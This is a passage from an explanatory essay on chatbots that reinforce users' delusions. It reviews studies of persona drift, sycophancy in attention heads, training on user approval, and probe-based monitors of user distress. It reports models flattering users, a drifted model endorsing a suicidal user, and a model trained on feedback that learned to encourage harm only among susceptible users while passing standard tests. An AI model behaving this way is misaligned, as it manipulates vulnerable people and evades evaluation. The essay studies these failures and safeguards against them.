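Here **m**_assistant is the average for ordinary replies and **m**_characters is the average across the characters. A high reading along **v** means the model is close to its usual assistant character. When the researchers steered models away from that character, the models took on other identities more readily. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

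Lu and colleagues tracked how the reading changes during a conversation by having other language models play users for up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved furthest after messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded descriptions of its experiences or asked for writing in a particular voice. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept them near the assistant end.

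The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than its previous position. A steady run of emotional messages could therefore keep a model far from its assistant character, and practical questions could bring it back. After a user cast Qwen 3 32B as an insider-trading broker, several requests for explanations returned it to its normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

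Drift may explain spirals about conscious AI better than it explains Ana's spiral. She writes mostly about pressure readings, discloses no distress and doesn't ask what the chatbot feels, so her messages might cause little drift.

Drift also doesn't always cause harm. When the researchers gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, its distance from the assistant end correlated only moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

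### What activation capping changes

Lu and colleagues counteract drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum reading, τ, along the axis:

**h′** = **h** − min(**v** · **h** − τ, 0) **v**

Suppose **v** has length 1 and τ is 5. If the reading is 2, the formula adds 3**v**, which raises it to 5. It leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, without lowering overall scores on tests of ability.

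The researchers also replayed several conversations with the same user messages and the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally told the user they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. With the cap, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

In another conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally spoke of leaving the world behind. The drifted model endorsed this. With the cap applied, Llama identified the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious emotional distress.

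Lu and colleagues write that the drifted model "fails to recognize" the emergency, but they infer this from its replies and report no probe for the user's distress. Llama wrote that the user was leaving behind "the pain, the suffering, and the heartache of the real world", so it had apparently registered the suffering. It may have missed the suicidal meaning, or registered it and written an approving reply anyway.

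The cap acts on layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, and information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. So for any given text, the layers below 56 compute the same activations with or without the cap. If those layers encode the emergency, they also encode it when the drifted model reads the same text without the cap, and the cap changes only what later layers do with it.

But although the user's messages were identical in both versions of the conversation, the capped model's input included its own steadier earlier replies. Those replies might have made the emergency easier to recognise. It is also possible that recognition depends on layers 56 and above, where the cap could have restored it directly.

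A cleaner experiment would keep the whole drifted transcript, apply the cap only to the final reply, and probe for suicidal distress below layer 56. If the probe detected distress and the capped reply mentioned it, drift probably blocked the response rather than the recognition. The Llama case shows that the model could produce a safer reply to the same user messages, but not whether recognition or response had failed.

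The conversations are weaker evidence than the tests on harmful requests, because they are single examples with simulated users and the researchers checked their chosen settings on these same cases.

### Attention heads that favour the user

Other researchers have traced sycophancy to particular attention heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then challenged the answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%.

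Linear probes could predict this behaviour from many parts of the models, with up to 99.6% accuracy from the full activation at one of Gemma's layers. Yet steering the full activations didn't make Gemma abandon fewer correct answers, and it helped Llama no more than random changes to its heads did. Steering a small set of heads in the middle layers worked better:

| What the researchers changed | Gemma: correct answers abandoned | Llama: correct answers abandoned |
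|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Full activations | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

While the model wrote its second answer, these heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology ("You're right to question me!"). They gave little weight to the correct first answer, which was still in the input. Other heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Because the sycophantic heads attend to the model's apology, apologising could contribute to the self-reinforcement that Mehta and colleagues measured in real spirals.

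That experiment doesn't establish whether the model still registers the error when it agrees with the user. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that it does. Pandey identified the attention heads whose output differed most between prompts in which the user stated a wrong answer and prompts in which the user stated the right one, then did the same for true and false statements with no user opinion. In twelve open-weight models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both comparisons.

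Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which helps the model avoid agreeing. Pandey's account is that when the model agrees anyway, something later in the computation has overridden the signal.

Training can change how often a model acts on the signal without removing it. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base but newer assistant training, did so 3.5% of the time. Yet the two tasks still shared 51 of the newer model's 72 top heads, compared with 57 in the older one.

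The evidence for "they know" is weaker than the title suggests. Pandey found the heads by averaging over prompts with a mistaken user, including those where the model held firm, so the signal could be weaker when the model gave in. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed the same after the heads were silenced, but it was 50% both times, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true.

For opinions, the same head positions were active, but they wrote in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for facts, and silencing them had small and inconsistent effects. Ana's theory lies somewhere between fact and opinion. "The sensor is working" is a factual claim, but no trivia database contains the answer. Neither study tested whether these heads carry any signal that a user is *unwell*.

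### Training on users' approval

These mechanisms all operate while a model is answering, but training may explain why they favour agreement. Before reports of AI psychosis were common, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model gave safe replies at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users.

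The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. These users' background descriptions implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harm among the susceptible users and behave properly with everyone else. When the researchers gave the trained model two messages that differed only in the user's character, it endorsed the harmful behaviour for one user and not for the other.

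The model in this experiment must have detected which users were susceptible, because it treated the two groups differently. It then used that information to get approval. When asked to reason before replying, a model trained with 10% susceptible users almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answer.

Adding safety examples to the training data, a common safeguard, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on standard tests. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test that doesn't include susceptible users can't show how a model treats them.

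The users and their approval were simulated, and the descriptions of the users made it fairly easy to spot which ones were susceptible. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on calling the users gullible, but the model still needed some cue to tell the groups apart. Ana's messages might not contain a cue that a small model would pick up.

Later work has examined the incentives more closely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of how training on human preferences can amplify agreement. Suppose a share p of the original model's replies endorse the user's belief, and these earn an average reward r_agree, while the others earn r_other. The first effect of training on the rate of endorsement is then proportional to

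p(1 − p)(r_agree − r_other)

If 40% of replies endorse the user's belief and earn 0.2 more reward on average than replies that don't, the covariance between endorsement and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. Because this covariance is positive, training makes endorsement more common. The paper proposes a penalty on agreement that cancels this effect.

The formula applies even if the model has no information about the user's health. But the reward gap can differ between users. If only susceptible users reward endorsement, the gap is positive only for them, and a model that can distinguish them from other users earns the most reward by agreeing only with them. Williams and colleagues observed this behavior.

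The size of the gap in real preference data is less clear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements. In one, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, which sampled people from five countries, the figures were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%), and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, preferred replies were more agreeable by a margin of 23.4 percentage points.

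Many developers now have language models grade replies during training, and the grading instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write instructions for valuing "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions it wrote rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

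They found a larger effect when a model had information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Memory notes about Ana might therefore make a chatbot more agreeable even if they helped it notice her decline.

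When given no profile, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it. Ana's certainty could have the same effect. The models appear to adjust to what the user will accept. But the study used synthetic users and didn't single out vulnerable ones, so it doesn't show that commercial chatbots target vulnerable users as Williams and colleagues' model did.

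### Agreement that needs no knowledge of distress

On the rival view, a chatbot can drive a user into a delusional spiral without detecting that the user is vulnerable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* supports this view with a simulation of a user deciding between two hypotheses, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In this example, vaccines are in fact safe, but the user starts out considering both hypotheses equally likely.

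In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most increase the user's belief in the stated opinion, even if it must invent evidence.

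The user updates by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief, but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report favouring "dangerous" therefore multiplies the odds of that belief by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. The researchers count a spiral as catastrophic when the user becomes 99% sure of the false belief, which means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, this takes only 12 more reports for the belief than against it.

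When the chatbot is always sycophantic, half of the simulated users reach that point. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, the rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Chatbots that invent evidence at random also cause some spirals, but fewer, because their errors don't follow the user's opinion.

Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduces the spirals but doesn't end them, because it can still choose which true evidence to report. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false belief 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that belief, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who says that vaccines are dangerous will therefore usually hear a true fact that seems to confirm it.

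Warning users that the chatbot may flatter them also helps, but only partly. Warned users estimate how sycophantic the chatbot is as they go and discount its reports when the flattery is obvious, but they remain vulnerable to a chatbot that is sycophantic only some of the time. Among warned users, a chatbot that selects which true facts to report causes more spirals than one that invents facts, probably because its bias is harder to detect.

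The simulation assumes that the chatbot has exact information about the opinion the user has just expressed and which way each piece of evidence would move them. The chatbot doesn't need information about which hypothesis is true or a memory of earlier rounds. It also doesn't need a measure of the user's confidence, because the most validating report is the same for a hesitant user as for a certain one. It has no information about distress, sleep or any change over time. A real chatbot has at least as much information as the simulated one, since Ana tells it what she thinks in nearly every message.

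The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require a chatbot to miss the user's decline, but it doesn't show how often real spirals happen this way. The simulated user has no friends, instruments or other sources of evidence, and the question has only two possible answers. The simulation also covers only false beliefs, not emotional crises. Impartial evidence might have changed Ana's mind about her sensor, but the user who told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind had made no factual claim to correct, and a safe reply depended on recognising what the message meant.

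## Could reading the model's internal state protect users?

If a chatbot doesn't reliably respond to a user's decline, its developer could run a separate monitor and step in when it raises an alarm. The monitor could be a classifier that reads the conversation or a probe that reads the chatbot's activations. Text classifiers are simpler and work with any chatbot, so a probe needs some advantage over them to be worth using.

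### A cheaper alarm

Reading a model's internal state can take far less computation than having another language model read the conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". They then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes and a mental-health collection. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as mid-sized language models given the same task. The probes needed roughly a millionth of the computation because they reused activations that Llama already computes to write its reply.

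Probes that used every token did best, while a probe that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The last position before the reply may therefore be a worse place to look for a summary of the user than it seemed.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model rechecks the ones where the probe is least certain. With one such language model, rechecking 40% of the cases worked as well as having the model judge all of them without the probe.

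These tests were easier than Ana's chat would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, and the researchers discarded cases it found ambiguous. Wording could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without the word "emergency". Its score could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one, such as a request for a holiday itinerary. This could be a problem in Ana's chat, where a few alarming remarks are scattered through weeks of talk about air pressure.

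McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether probes can detect anything that text monitors can't. A probe could, however, add information about the chatbot. If a text classifier flags Ana's chat but a well-tested probe gives a low reading, the chatbot has probably not detected her state, and a warning in its prompt might help. If both flag the chat, the developer has to change how the chatbot responds. Probes may therefore be more useful for working out why a chatbot fails than for finding users in trouble.

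### What developers use now

Google has added activation probes to its production Gemini models, according to Kramár and colleagues, whose own probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes another system for the same purpose and notes that each new type of harm would need its own training data, policy and evaluations. The policy alone would be hard to write for delusions. When OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

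No developer appears to have announced a probe for user distress, though a company could use one without saying so. The safeguards OpenAI describes work on the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and a router that can pass sensitive conversations to a safer model. Human reviewers read chats in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

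Searching chats for signs of distress is fairly new. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while many of the early spirals were happening, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching for distress.

The current alerts may also miss many cases. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents with 450 prompts about teen safety and triggered only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings, and some of the prompts may not have called for an alert.

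Training chatbots better may reduce the need for a monitor. In August 2026, Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of commercial and open models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Apart from showing banners that list sources of help, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the same models without the app, so any monitoring the apps do doesn't seem to improve the replies much.

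### Giving the chatbot a delusion score

A monitor could also pass its reading to the chatbot so the chatbot can adjust. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Psychosis* with a text classifier. They trained it on 3,000 Reddit posts, half from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices and half from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. The classifier gives each message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the message contains delusion-related language.

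The researchers had a language model imitate individual Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts, and talk to a chatbot for 34 turns. When the simulated users came from the first group of forums, their scores rose as they talked. The researchers then repeated the conversations, putting the user's latest score into the chatbot's prompt at every turn. The scores now fell:

| Chatbot | Average change per turn, no score given | Average change per turn, score given |
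|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

The chatbots became more cautious, asking neutral questions instead of elaborating on the user's ideas. This is a better result than Goel and colleagues got by labelling posts about suicide, which didn't make replies safer. But their study assessed the replies, while this one measured the language of a simulated user. A language model playing a user tends to follow the tone of the conversation, so a calmer chatbot could make the simulated user calmer without showing that anyone's beliefs would change. A real person might keep the belief and look for a more agreeable chatbot.

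The score is also a rough measure of delusion. Several of the forums were about depersonalisation, a feeling of being unreal that people can have without believing anything false. When two people labelled 100 posts by hand, they agreed with the forum-based labels 80% of the time.

A probe's reading could replace the score in this set-up, but nothing in the study suggests it would work better. The text classifier needed no access to the chatbot's activations, and it worked with all three models.

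### Why most alarms would be false

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, although its audience has grown from more than 900 million weekly users (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) to more than a billion (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If the share has stayed the same, that is about 700,000 people a week.

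Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of the people who show no signs. Among a million users, 700 show signs and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. The share of flagged users who are true cases is

630 / (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9%

Among a billion users, the detector would flag more than ten million a week, and about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. No team could read that many chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content it is supposed to review.

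Those assumptions are generous. If the scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, as in the triage example earlier, a detector this good would have an AUROC of about 0.995. At the same 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and their best language model caught 55%. If a detector of psychosis or mania did equally well, only 3% to 4% of flagged users would be true cases. Flagging individual messages would be even less accurate, because OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages contain possible signs. Even if the detector caught 90% of those messages, they would make up less than 1% of the messages it flagged.

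The same hypothetical detector's flags would be correct more often if it looked for a broader category of problems. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Anthropic, which ran the study, puts moderate vulnerability at about one in 55. If the detector looked for severe vulnerability, about 23% of its flags would be correct.

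That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because it counts conversations instead of people and its definition of vulnerability includes bereavement and isolation as well as illness. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so some of the "severe" cases may be moderate.

A 6% chance that a flag is right may be enough to justify some responses. If the chatbot only asks how the user has been sleeping, the other 94% of flagged users lose very little, but 6% is far too low to justify messaging a user's family.

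### Watching the same user for weeks

Spirals last for weeks, so a detector can check the same user more than once. The odds that a user is a true case start at about 1 to 1,400, and each flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. One flag raises the odds to about 1 to 16, and a second flag the following week raises them to nearly 6 to 1, or 85%. Requiring two flags reduces the share of true cases caught from 90% to 81%.

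This assumes that the errors in different weeks are independent, and many won't be. A novelist writing about a persecuted genius will set off the detector every week until the book is finished. So will someone who enjoys arguing that the universe is a simulation. The table shows how often a flagged user would be a true case if some of the first week's false alarms came from people the detector always gets wrong:

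| Flagged in | All errors independent | One in ten false alarms recurs every week | Half of false alarms recur every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Two weeks running | 85% | 34% | 10% |
| Three weeks running | 99.8% | 34% | 9% |

Even if only a tenth of the false alarms recur every week, two out of three people flagged three weeks in a row are flagged wrongly. Waiting more weeks doesn't help, because the remaining false alarms keep recurring. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found some sign of this when a probe combined with a weaker language model worked better than either alone.

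Comparing each user with their own past would fix many of the recurring errors. The novelist's readings start high and stay high, while Ana's rise. But it would miss Ben, who was already sleeping two hours a night when he wrote his first message. It also requires the probe's direction to keep its meaning for weeks, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a direction's meaning can reverse within one conversation.

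Text can carry some of this history too. In OpenAI's tests, its safety summaries and the training that came with them improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistake about a user's mental health could affect later chats.

### Consent

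A monitor that estimates whether someone is psychotic makes a medical inference that the person didn't ask for. Shimgekar and colleagues note that such scores may count as health-related data, and that advertisers could use them to exploit vulnerable people. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation and surveillance easier. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues studied learned to single out susceptible users, which suggests that such misuse is plausible.

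Chatbots already infer some of these traits, but reading the inferences with a probe can create a record that a company can search, sell or hand over in a lawsuit. A developer could limit the harm by using each reading for a single reply and then deleting it. But detecting a decline requires keeping readings for weeks, and together they amount to a psychiatric record. Privacy rules restricted *Who's in Charge?* to single transcripts, which protected users but prevented the study from tracking anyone's deterioration across chats.

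Developers could instead ask permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone for the company to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. When the automated system detects a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. A trained reviewer then checks the case, which OpenAI aims to complete within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up and doesn't see the chat.

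An opt-in feature helps only those who turn it on. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting up the feature may be difficult for someone in crisis. People in a delusional spiral have even less reason to look for it, because they may feel things are going well. Anthropic found that users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

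Psychiatry has a partial answer in the advance directive, in which a person who is well writes down what should happen if they become ill. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for chatbots. Someone who has had a manic episode could ask the chatbot to mention it if they later report sleeping very little. This wouldn't help people having a first episode, who made up most of the cases in the hospital review that Dolan described.

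Another option is to monitor the chatbot instead of the user. A classifier could check whether the chatbot is calling an untested theory a breakthrough, and activation capping limits how far the chatbot drifts from its usual character. Neither requires a judgement about anyone's mental health. In Ana's case, checking for praise might work better than checking her, because the praise appears every week and she never says she is unwell. But if a user hints at suicide, the chatbot may need to recognise the hint, even if everything it has said so far was reasonable.

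### Clumsy responses

Even when a monitor correctly flags a user, the chatbot's response can do harm. Someone who believes that hidden forces are watching them could take a message from an automated monitor as proof. A user who regularly talks only to the chatbot may feel abandoned if it suddenly switches to a script of helpline numbers. The people flagged by mistake would include novelists, religious believers and scientists with odd ideas. Treating them as patients would insult them and teach them to hide things from the chatbot.

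The usual reply is that the chatbot should match its response to the confidence of the reading. Pendse and colleagues call this intervention titration, after the practice of adjusting a drug's dose. If the signal for Ana were weak, the chatbot might stop praising the theory and suggest testing the sensor against another one. If it were stronger, the chatbot might ask about her sleep and whether she has talked to anyone about the pattern. Most healthy hobbyists would find the first suggestion useful, so a false alarm would do them little harm. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on real users. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the chatbot would need detailed instructions for each step, in addition to the reading.

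### Should users see the reading?

It is hard to defend a chatbot that secretly estimates a user's sanity and changes its behaviour in response. Chen and colleagues' dashboard showed users the chatbot's estimates about them, but these covered traits such as age and education, which users can easily check.

Pendse and colleagues warn that distress can lead people to read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves, jump to conclusions, and accept new information as fact, especially from an apparent authority. Some people already treat chatbots as authorities. In an interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, a user described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science". Extra detail about how a system reached its answer may only make the answer seem more trustworthy. Researchers tested their explanations on people in fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI systems.

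A display reading "possible mania: 6%" would therefore be a poor way to warn Ana. She might dismiss it, or decide that the people who want her pattern had tampered with the chatbot. Someone else might be frightened by a warning that is wrong 94% of the time.

Pendse and colleagues want chatbots to help people reflect on what they read instead of giving them a verdict. For Ana, that could mean showing her that she reported six hours of sleep in the first week, four in the third and two in the fifth, and asking what she makes of the change. She could still explain the change away, but she could check the numbers against her own messages. The chatbot wouldn't need a diagnosis or a probe to do this, but it would need access to her earlier messages and a reason to bring them up.
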